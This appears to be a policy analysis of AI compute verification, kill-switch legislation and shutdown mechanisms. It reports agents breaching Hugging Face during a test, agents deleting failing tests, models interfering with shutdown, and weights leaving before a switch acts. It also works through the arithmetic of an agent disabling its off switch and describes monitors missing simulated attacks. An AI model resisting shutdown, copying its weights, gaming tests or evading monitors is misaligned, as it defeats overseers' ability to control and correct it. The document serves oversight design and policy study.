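During training, chips must repeatedly combine their updates to the model, whereas servers answering customers exchange very little data with each other. Inspectors could use this difference. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, each exchange is about 2 terabytes. Sending that over a 25-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 11 minutes, while an ordinary training step might last 10 seconds. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that slow cables between chips could let a data centre run models but not train them.

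Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, because the model runs inference each time it attempts a task. A developer could spread these attempts across servers that appear to be serving customers and send only the results to a smaller training cluster.

A more reliable check would have the developer declare its work and let inspectors repeat a sample of it on chips that both sides trust. Suppose the inspectors divide the 90-day run into 10-minute pieces, and the developer has falsified 5 percent of them. If the inspectors repeat 60 random pieces, they have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false piece, and 1,000 trusted chips could repeat all 60 in under two weeks. The inspectors would still have to recognise the false piece, which is difficult if the developer wrote its code to deceive them.

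Inspectors also cannot find undeclared work by sampling. They would use power meters and similar sensors to estimate the total computation the chips did, but a small error in that estimate could let a developer hide a lot of work. If the developer claimed that its chips did useful work at 35 percent of capacity when they achieved 40 percent, it could hide about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in the 90 days, which is more than the European threshold for systemic risk.

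Chips could instead keep a record themselves. Some already have secure boot, which lets them start only approved system software, and confidential computing, which protects data during processing and can confirm which program is running. Under a treaty, these features would have to resist tampering by a government that owns the chips and may have helped make them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that designs that can withstand covert tampering by a state are two to five years away, although weaker versions might take only months.

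*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines such methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. The researchers hope that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

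That redundancy does not exist yet. If each layer independently missed half of all violations, the six together would miss only 1 in 64. But Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them. The three human layers are available sooner, but a small, loyal team might defeat them all at once, so the six together could currently miss closer to 1 in 2.

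For now, strong assurance would require inspectors in the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency supports its nuclear inspectors with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner could switch the chips off. Inspectors could easily check that the chips were off, but the owner would also lose all lawful use of them.

### The chip rules in the draft treaty

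The draft treaty makes monitored sites the basis of a worldwide limit on training. It covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to move all such clusters into declared sites and submit a register of their location, type, number and connections. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval, and even broken chips would count until inspectors had witnessed their destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and production would stop at any factory they could not monitor.

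| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval in advance, approved methods only, monitoring during the run |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23, as further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The limits on clusters reinforce the limits on training, because an unregistered cluster could hardly complete a banned run alone. By the treaty's estimate, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

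The middle band is far too broad. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^22 operations costs about $14,000, which a university department can afford. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing, after getting access to all its code and training data. The treaty allows its technical body to presume approval for safe uses. Unless the body used that power broadly, thousands of ordinary projects would have to wait for inspections that would reveal little.

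The treaty is also too permissive about inference. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a terabyte of model weights and so run a frontier model. Scher and colleagues accepted this because, in August 2025, running existing models did not seem to speed up AI research much. METR's later findings at Anthropic make that assumption hard to maintain.

### How governments could lose this option

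The problem with inference is central to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Peter Barnett, who also works at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty, asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so a few years from now.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it may take only a few, so he argues that governments need to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. He also counts as dangerous any model that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, and any that someone could modify to be catastrophically dangerous or to give such help. Deleting such a model afterwards would not be enough, because training spreads many copies across many chips, and no one knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. From then on, governments would have to monitor even small clusters.

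Barnett lists 15 developments, in four groups, that could take the option away.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | |
| Training thresholds | | Distributed training, failure of research limits | Algorithmic progress, new methods that need less training compute |
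| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can survive without people |
| Politics | Company influence, refusal of inspections, weak deterrence | Society's dependence on AI, geopolitical change | |

These developments reinforce one another. More efficient training, for example, makes every untracked chip more useful. Barnett also thinks nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should take cheap precautions now. They could track chips, fund monitoring research, keep chipmaking concentrated, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. None of this would stop AI development, but he argues it would keep a later halt possible.

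The evidence on smuggling partly supports him. Smugglers have already moved enough chips for a large cluster, and the danger depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, even if most of the world's supply is accounted for. But anyone who wants to use 10,000 smuggled chips together has to put them somewhere with about 14 megawatts of power, so a large data centre can still be detected even if smuggling has made the sales register wrong. Smuggling matters much more if developers can train on scattered chips.

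Distributed training is meant to allow that. Groups of chips work separately and exchange updates occasionally, instead of combining their results at every step. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, they might exchange them every 500 steps. In the example with slow cables, the 11-minute transfer would then happen once every 83 minutes. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The training used about 6 × 10^22 operations, which is already above the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring.

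Under the treaty's assumptions, 24 hidden sites of 16 chips each could reach 10^24 operations in about a month if they lost no efficiency. The chips would cost about $12 million. Linking the sites for one job would break the treaty, but inspectors would have trouble finding them. Memory is a stronger obstacle, because training often takes about 16 bytes per weight, so one site could train a model of only about 80 billion weights. To train a larger model together, the sites would have to exchange data constantly, which slow connections make impractical. Distributed training therefore seriously threatens a cap of 10^24 operations but, so far, is a much weaker threat to limits on the largest frontier runs.

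Barnett's figures for training and inference are sound, but his conclusion is too broad. Sixteen chips can run one or two copies of the model, which might be enough to help a terrorist or to let an agent break into other computers and spread. Running 1,000 copies at once takes 8,000 to 16,000 chips, which governments could probably find. Automated AI research at a dangerous speed would probably require many copies and a lot of computing power for experiments. So even after a dangerous model existed, governments could still restrain its large-scale use, though not every use.

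The greater weakness is in monitoring training. A 90-day run of 10^25 operations needs only about 3,200 of the example's chips, and Anthropic has built frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations. If efficiency keeps improving, dangerous training runs will become small enough that governments have trouble finding them. That supports Barnett's case for acting early, even if the opportunity to act shrinks gradually.

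His advice to keep chipmaking concentrated also has a drawback. Export controls give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, and foreign inspectors could inspect it only if China agreed.

### The surveillance objection

A government that monitored every chip could watch almost anything people do with computers. Current proposals are far narrower. They would not cover phones, laptops or games consoles, and few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips.

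The narrow scope may not last. If training becomes six times as efficient every year, a regulator would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to less than one within about 19 months to keep the same level of protection. At the older rate of three times a year, which Scher and colleagues use, this would take about two and a half years. They accept that consumer computers could eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. To avoid having to monitor them, they would restrict research that makes training more efficient, which would protect private computing but limit scientific freedom.

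They answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that letting a company build superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of it, and that governments already conduct surveillance and inspect nuclear plants. The first argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is close. The second is weak because many critics also object to the existing surveillance.

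Careful design could limit how much data monitoring exposes. A regulator could begin with sites of more than 10,000 chips, which only large companies and governments are likely to own. At those sites, it could examine only jobs that use thousands of chips for weeks, so a hospital renting eight chips to analyse scans would not have to show anyone its data. Monitoring devices could report only whether a job matched its declaration and keep the underlying data in the building. Nobody has shown that such devices are secure enough for a treaty between rival countries, but a domestic regulator could accept less secure ones because it can also rely on courts and search warrants.

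The most dangerous feature would be one that let an outside authority switch off a chip, because whoever controlled it could use it against a political opponent or a trading rival. The draft treaty allows for remote deactivation when inspectors cannot verify compliance. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any deactivation. A government that only wants to know what chips are doing does not need to build this function.

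## What would a law requiring a kill switch oblige developers to do?

A government can require AI developers to keep an off switch of their own and use it on the government's order, rather than put one in the chips. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, takes this approach and would put the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in charge. DHS would have no direct access to a developer's servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out, so the company would have to carry out the shutdown itself.

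The bill is with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to "covered technology", an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If the threshold counts only the final training run, the bill would miss many strong models. At the rental prices used earlier, 10^26 operations cost roughly $60 million to $140 million, and most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. If the threshold also counts experiments, generating artificial data and abandoned runs, many of those models would probably exceed it. The word "developed" supports the wider reading, but the bill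 does not settle the question.

A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company need not have trained the model, so a software firm that earned that much from a product built on someone else's model would have the same duties, although it could switch off only its own product. Companies that offer a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

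If DHS applies the revenue test to each model separately, the law would not cover a model in the calendar year of its release. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so even if it earned $3 billion by December, the law would not apply to it until January 2028. By then its developer might have replaced it. If DHS adds up the revenue from all of a company's large systems, the law would cover every major developer from the start. The sponsors presumably intended this, and the bill should make it explicit.

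DHS would act through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the law's enactment and then every year. CISA would have to consider the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do, and how developers make their weights available. It could therefore correct the revenue test, or extend the law to a company that offers its weights for download but earns little from them.

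### What a developer would have to be able to do

A covered company would need the technical ability to stop the model's inference, end users' access to it, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. If a company sold access to a model and also ran 1,000 copies of it to write code on its own network, ending users' access would cut off the customers but leave the copies running. Stopping inference would halt the copies too. The bill does not define "shut down", which might mean only stopping inference or might also mean removing the weights from every server.

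The list does not include training. A broad reading of "stop inference" would interrupt reinforcement learning, which relies on inference, but a developer could argue that a switch that did not shut down its training cluster still complied.

A developer would first need an up-to-date list of every place its model runs, including rented cloud servers and private installations at customers' sites. It would need a way to cancel the login details of users and agents and to stop the programs that serve the model in all those places. It would also need someone on duty with the authority to act, and contracts that oblige its cloud suppliers to respond at night. Developers that host their own models already have much of this, because they regularly replace old models and ban accounts, so the duty would cost them far less than a safety case.

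The bill sets no time limit for a shutdown and requires no drills. CISA could add both in the binding rule it would have to issue within 90 days. It would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but these would not be due until 180 days after enactment. Companies might therefore have to build their switches before seeing the standards.

Many emergencies would call for something milder than a shutdown. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu says developers would have to maintain the ability to throttle a system, or slow it down, but under the bill's text DHS would only have to consider requiring such measures. These include limiting a model's speed, users or computing power, disabling one of its abilities, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

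The law should require these options. Hospitals might use the model to schedule operations, for example, and its agents might begin misusing their ability to run commands. The developer could then disable that ability or move the hospitals to last year's version, and patients would keep their appointments. If officials could only shut the model down completely or do nothing, they would probably wait too long to act.

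### When the government could give an order

DHS could issue an emergency order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Only one of the bill's four kinds of covered incident requires harm, namely unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The others are interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples of such a scenario include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the power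 more narrowly, as one for cases in which a deployed model causes catastrophic harm.

DHS could therefore act early against a system that was escaping control, as soon as the model gained access to its own weights and before it had copied them. But if evaluators found that a new model could design a pandemic virus, DHS could not order anything until an incident took place. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend development suits that kind of danger better. It would cover an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

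The loss-of-control definition is also too broad. An agent that passes a coding task by deleting the test it keeps failing is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. If agents cheated in 1 percent of a million runs a day, a developer could have 10,000 covered incidents a day, and the bill would require a report on each within 15 days of the developer learning of it. DHS could not read them all, and it would have legal grounds for an order at almost any time. The main limit would be that the order must be proportionate. Covering only incidents above a minimum level of seriousness would solve both problems.

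It is harder to say whether misuse counts as unintended conduct. If a terrorist used a model to kill 20 people, the deaths might count because the developer would not have intended them. But the bill refers to conduct unintended by "a developer or operator" and does not define an operator. A lawyer could argue that a terrorist who ran the system was its operator, and that the conduct was therefore intended.

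### What would happen after an order

The company would have to obey the order "as soon as practicable". It would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of its operation), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would then have to verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, and report to Congress on the incident and its response.

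Investigators need the weights to find out why a model behaved as it did. Anthropic revised its explanation of its own incidents partly by re-running one of them. But keeping the weights means the dangerous model still exists as a file that somebody could steal or restart. The duty to preserve evidence also begins too late, because it starts with the order. A developer could learn of an incident and delete its logs on the usual schedule before any order arrived without breaking this rule.

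The company would have 48 hours after DHS gave its order to petition for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. DHS would then have five days to decide, and if it did not respond, the petition would be denied. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. Appeals courts can normally suspend an agency's order while they hear a case, and the bill does not remove that power. The bill does not specify when an order should end, though, so a company that had fixed the fault would depend on DHS or a court to let it restart.

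Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. An order to stop all its models for a week would cost it about $1.3 billion in revenue. If it ignored the order, it could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, about 11 percent of its daily revenue. For other violations, such as having no switch, the maximum penalty is $2 million a day, about 1 percent of daily revenue.

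A company just above the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, and the top penalty would be nearly 15 times that. A flat fine is therefore ruinous for the smallest covered companies but affordable for the largest, whose systems are the most likely to need stopping. Congress could instead set the maximum as a share of revenue.

The largest companies would still have reasons to obey. DHS could ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court could hold executives who defied its order in contempt and even jail them. But a lawsuit takes time, and an emergency order has to work within hours.

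A clause on minor faults weakens the penalties further. Under the bill, a lapse caused by a "technical defect" is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That makes sense for a late form, but read literally, the clause would also excuse a company whose switch failed during an emergency if it repaired the switch within a month. At $20 million a day, that could cancel up to $600 million in fines. The clause should not cover emergency orders, because the risk of a fine for a broken switch gives a company a reason to test it beforehand.

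### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran cited the breach when they presented the bill, but Broadband Breakfast notes that it began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Either fact might put the breach outside the bill's scope.

A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Some exclusion of this kind is necessary because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a developer that had to report to DHS each time they succeeded would have a reason to test less.

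The breach is arguably excluded, because the agents were trying to complete set tasks and OpenAI itself described the incident as part of an internal evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's environment evidently was not controlled. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Because a controlled environment is part of the definition of red-teaming, other structured testing can presumably happen without one.

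The opposite argument is that an agent has left the test once it leaves the environment its developer set up, whatever it is still trying to achieve. OpenAI's test was supposed to take place on OpenAI's computers, but the agents did damage at Hugging Face, which had never agreed to be a target. This reading fits the purpose of the exclusion better, since a developer can test its models honestly without permission to harm strangers. It would also stop companies from avoiding the law by describing risky internal work as an evaluation.

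The first argument is closer to the bill's wording, and a company facing a fine of $20 million a day would certainly use it. CISA could not settle the question by rule, because it can revise the definitions of covered entities and covered technology but not of covered incidents. Congress could settle it by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system affects a computer or person outside the test without permission. All the main incidents of 2026 began in tests, so without that sentence the bill might not apply to the kind of failure its sponsors cited.

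It is unclear whether the bill covers the unreleased model. OpenAI as a company easily meets the revenue test and offers hosted services, and the bill requires a covered entity to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". That could mean any large system the company owns, released or not. On a narrower reading, a company becomes a covered entity only through the particular system it sells, and has duties only for that system. This would exclude an unreleased model, which has no customers or revenue. The broader reading is at least as natural, and CISA could settle the question by rule.

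Even if the bill had applied, an order would probably have changed little. DHS would have had nobody to order until OpenAI's own alarm went off, and the company began stopping the runs the same day. OpenAI's report would have been due on August 3, 15 days after the alarm and almost two weeks after the company's public announcement. An order could still have secured the evidence and let the government check that every run had stopped.

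In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Earlier rules in California and Europe

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" (quoted in CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself and any modified versions under the developer's control. Developers would have needed this capability before training began. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut off a customer's training or use of a model.

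SB 1047 was stricter about training than the AI Kill Switch Act, but it gave no official an emergency power to order a shutdown. Each developer would have specified in its own safety plan when it would shut down a model. The duty would have covered only models that companies "directly control" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'*, 2026), so a developer would not have had to disable weights that others had downloaded.

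Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he was concerned that it would stifle innovation and that the smaller models it exempted could also be dangerous. His concern about innovation is a weak objection to the shutdown clause alone, because developers can build a switch for hosted models cheaply. His point about smaller models has become stronger as training has grown more efficient, and it applies equally to the AI Kill Switch Act, which uses the same $100 million figure. Newsom also wanted any Californian law to rest on "empirical evidence and science" (quoted in Stein and Harris (2025), *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*). The incidents of 2026 have since provided some of that evidence.

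The EU AI Act deals with stopping AI in two places, one of which covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run power grids. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. These duties have not yet taken effect. They concern a particular product and the staff who use it, so an employer could stop its hiring software while the underlying model kept running for everyone else.

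Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $17 billion every quarter, 3 percent is about $2 billion, equal to 102 days of the top American penalty. But withdrawal only takes the model off the European market, so the developer could keep using it in its American laboratories. The Act also generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on sale, so it would have been of little use against the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

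### California's new plan

Newsom changed his position after the breach. On September 18, 2026, he signed an executive order directing state agencies to consult four experts and recommend how the law could require a kill switch, though the order itself did not require one. It called for a switch that an independent organisation would keep checking, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and the professors Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich.

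The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (November 16), recommends that companies develop verified protocols for containing dangerous models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The developer would have to act first. Saxena explains in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the state would step in when a system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it.

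UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control to issue an emergency order. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards.

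| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | AI Kill Switch Act | California's 2026 plan | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer be able to stop training? | Yes | Not stated | Yes | No |
| Who can order a stop? | No official; the developer decides | DHS | State officials | The Commission, for the European market |
| What justifies it? | Conditions in the developer's plan | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate |
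| Who checks the switch? | A yearly outside auditor | DHS, after an order | Independent organisations, regularly | Nobody |

California's trigger improves on the federal bill's by letting officials act on strong evidence before an incident. It also prevents minor cheating from justifying an order. The word "imminent" is its weak point, because a model that had secretly copied its weights to an outside server might not threaten a catastrophe for months. Officials would then have to rely on the separate ground of loss of control. Developers would also have 48 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. For the Hugging Face breach, the deadline would have been July 21, the day OpenAI made its announcement.

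None of this is law yet. Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, thinks a special session is unlikely because the new legislature meets for only about two hours on December 7 and then breaks until January 4, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office (KALW, *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026). Newsom also plans an executive order to help state agencies put new AI rules into effect faster (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, 2026). Becerra has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Rob Wiblin, who supports the plan, thinks a court challenge is a bigger risk to it than Congress overriding it (*California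 has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*).

This plan would require more of developers than the federal bill would. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reports that each company would have to agree with its cloud providers on procedures for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would test these procedures regularly and check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The state acknowledges in its report that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

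## Would a shutdown mechanism work when it was needed?

A company can comply with every clause of a kill-switch law and still fail to stop a dangerous system. A shutdown succeeds only if five conditions hold:

1. Someone notices the danger.
2. Whoever has the authority decides in time.
3. The order reaches every running copy.
4. The system does not interfere.
5. The harm stops when the system stops.

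Even if each condition held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59 percent of the time.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Trading firms have relied on fast automated systems for much longer than AI developers have. One of their worst failures happened on August 1, 2012, at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC, the market regulator, published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

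Knight was installing new software for sending orders to the market, and a technician missed one of eight servers. That server still held a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. New orders activated the old function, which no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

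Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff did not normally read such messages. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop at the account's limit would have triggered within the first second.

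Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began to malfunction in the same way. Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system.

An SEC rule already required brokers to have controls against such errors. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the order-sending software failed. A regulator who accepted a similar list from an AI developer would learn little about its kill switch. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake, but had corrected only that fault. This weakens the argument that paying for small accidents leads companies to fix the causes of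 large ones.

OpenAI has since adopted the kind of default that Knight lacked. When an AI monitor flags an agent's activity as apparently dangerous, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they must pause the activity, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But at Knight's average rate of loss, half an hour would have cost about $307 million. OpenAI's goal is a fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, which would be faster but would depend entirely on the alarm. In tests of an Anthropic monitor, 20 of 40 simulated attacks went undetected in all ten trials.

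Knight's faulty software was easier to stop than a rogue AI would be. It ran on a handful of servers that the firm controlled, could not copy itself and did nothing to stay on. Knight also bore most of the loss, so it had a strong reason to stop it. Even so, switching the software off did not end the harm, because the firm still held billions of dollars' worth of positions it did not want.

### Five cases

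How many of the conditions hold depends mostly on who controls the computers.

| Where the model runs | Does anyone notice? | Is a decision likely in time? | Can the order reach every copy? | Could the system interfere? | Does the harm stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers, for customers | Often | Yes, with staff on duty | Yes | With difficulty | Mostly, but services that rely on the model fail |
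| Only inside the developer | Late, in the 2026 incidents | Yes, after an alarm | Yes, unless weights have left | More easily, if agents share a network with the switch | Not if it has already spread malicious software |
| In a customer's private installation | If the customer is watching | Only if both companies have a plan | With the customer's help | Depends on the customer's security | Mostly |
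| On anyone's computers, from open weights | Rarely | Nobody can decide for all users | No | Its user can remove any switch | Only on machines that comply |
| On unknown computers, from stolen or self-copied weights | Perhaps only when it does damage | Only after investigators trace it | No | Most easily | Not while any copy is running |

**Hosted models.** Critics often point out that AI systems have no single off switch. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that they run in data centres around the world, with backup systems that protect their work during an outage. This is a good objection to cutting the power to one building, since the work might resume in another, but a weaker one to a software switch, because a developer that controls all the servers can stop the model on all of them at once.

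The more likely difficulty is that a developer will be reluctant to shut its model down. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt customers' work overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller firms to suffer most, because many depend on the same few models and cannot afford alternatives. Developers would find it easier to act quickly if their customers had a tested fallback.

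An unreleased internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI disclosed that the agents also compromised parts of its research infrastructure. If a developer keeps its shutdown controls on the same network as its agents, an agent that breaks out of a test might reach them. The controls should therefore be on separate computers, with login details that no agent can use.

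Limiting how fast the weights can leave the building is also as important as a fast shutdown, because the switch can't stop a copy that is already elsewhere. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to transfer, so a copy could be gone before OpenAI's 30 minutes ran out. A daily cap on outgoing traffic, like the one in the safety-case example, would lengthen the transfer to months.

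A bank might run a model on its own servers, where the developer cannot reach it. The developer would have to contact the bank and rely on its staff to know how to stop the model. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to stop an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but the figure is high even allowing for that.

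Customers can buy tools for this. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's entire account, and that blocks the login details the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Such a tool can protect the bank's systems even if the model keeps running. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should trigger the shutdown. Their contract should settle this in advance.

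A developer could also make the installation stop unless it received a fresh authorisation every day. That would work with a cooperative customer, but someone with the weights and enough skill could remove the check.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove such a check too. The developer could take down its own download page and ask cloud companies to stop hosting the model. Many of these companies would probably agree, which would cut off most casual users but not a determined criminal with a private server.

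A shutdown switch built into the chips would reach further. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid operating licence, though older chips would still run the model. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist, but that engineers would have to strengthen them against sophisticated attacks and countries would have to coordinate to put them in all cutting-edge AI chips.

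**Stolen or self-copied weights.** Before anyone can stop an escaped model, they have to know what they are dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a crisis exercise in which participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. Hugging Face had the same problem in July.

Investigators would then have to find the copies. Each copy of a frontier model needs a specialised server, which its owner can unplug, so investigators might be able to contain a few escaped copies if they found them quickly. A smaller model could run on many more machines, which would make its copies harder to find.

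Even after every known copy had stopped running, it would be hard to prove that the model had been deleted. Barnett points out that even tamper-proof logs of the training run would not solve this, because someone, most easily the developer, might recover the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips as they work. Inspectors who began watching a company after a dangerous model appeared could also have missed a copy that left the day before. They can confirm that particular machines have stopped running a model, which is useful, but they can't certify that no copies exist.

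### Why a system might resist

A system can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no wish to live. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of completing a long task if it keeps running, but there is a 20 percent chance that someone will stop it first. Its overall chance of success is 72 percent, and disabling its shutdown switch would raise that to 90 percent. If the agent ranked plans only by their chance of success, it would disable the switch, whether the task was curing a disease or sorting invoices.

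Some researchers reply that a machine has no reason to resist unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. The arithmetic shows that a system can have a reason without such programming, but only if it pursues its goal single-mindedly, understands that it might be stopped and can do something about it. Today's agents partly fit that description. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* interprets the July breach as a system pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend, which is a similar motive. Fortune (2026) reports that some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. But in the incidents of 2026, developers could stop their models once they tried.

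### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model of a robot and a human to study whether a system would leave its off switch alone if it were unsure what people wanted. The robot can take an action at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or press the switch. It aims to benefit the human but does not know exactly how much the action would help or hurt.

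In an invented example, the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a human who judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting helps the robot because the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so the robot can learn from the human's decision whether the action is a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or switching itself off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

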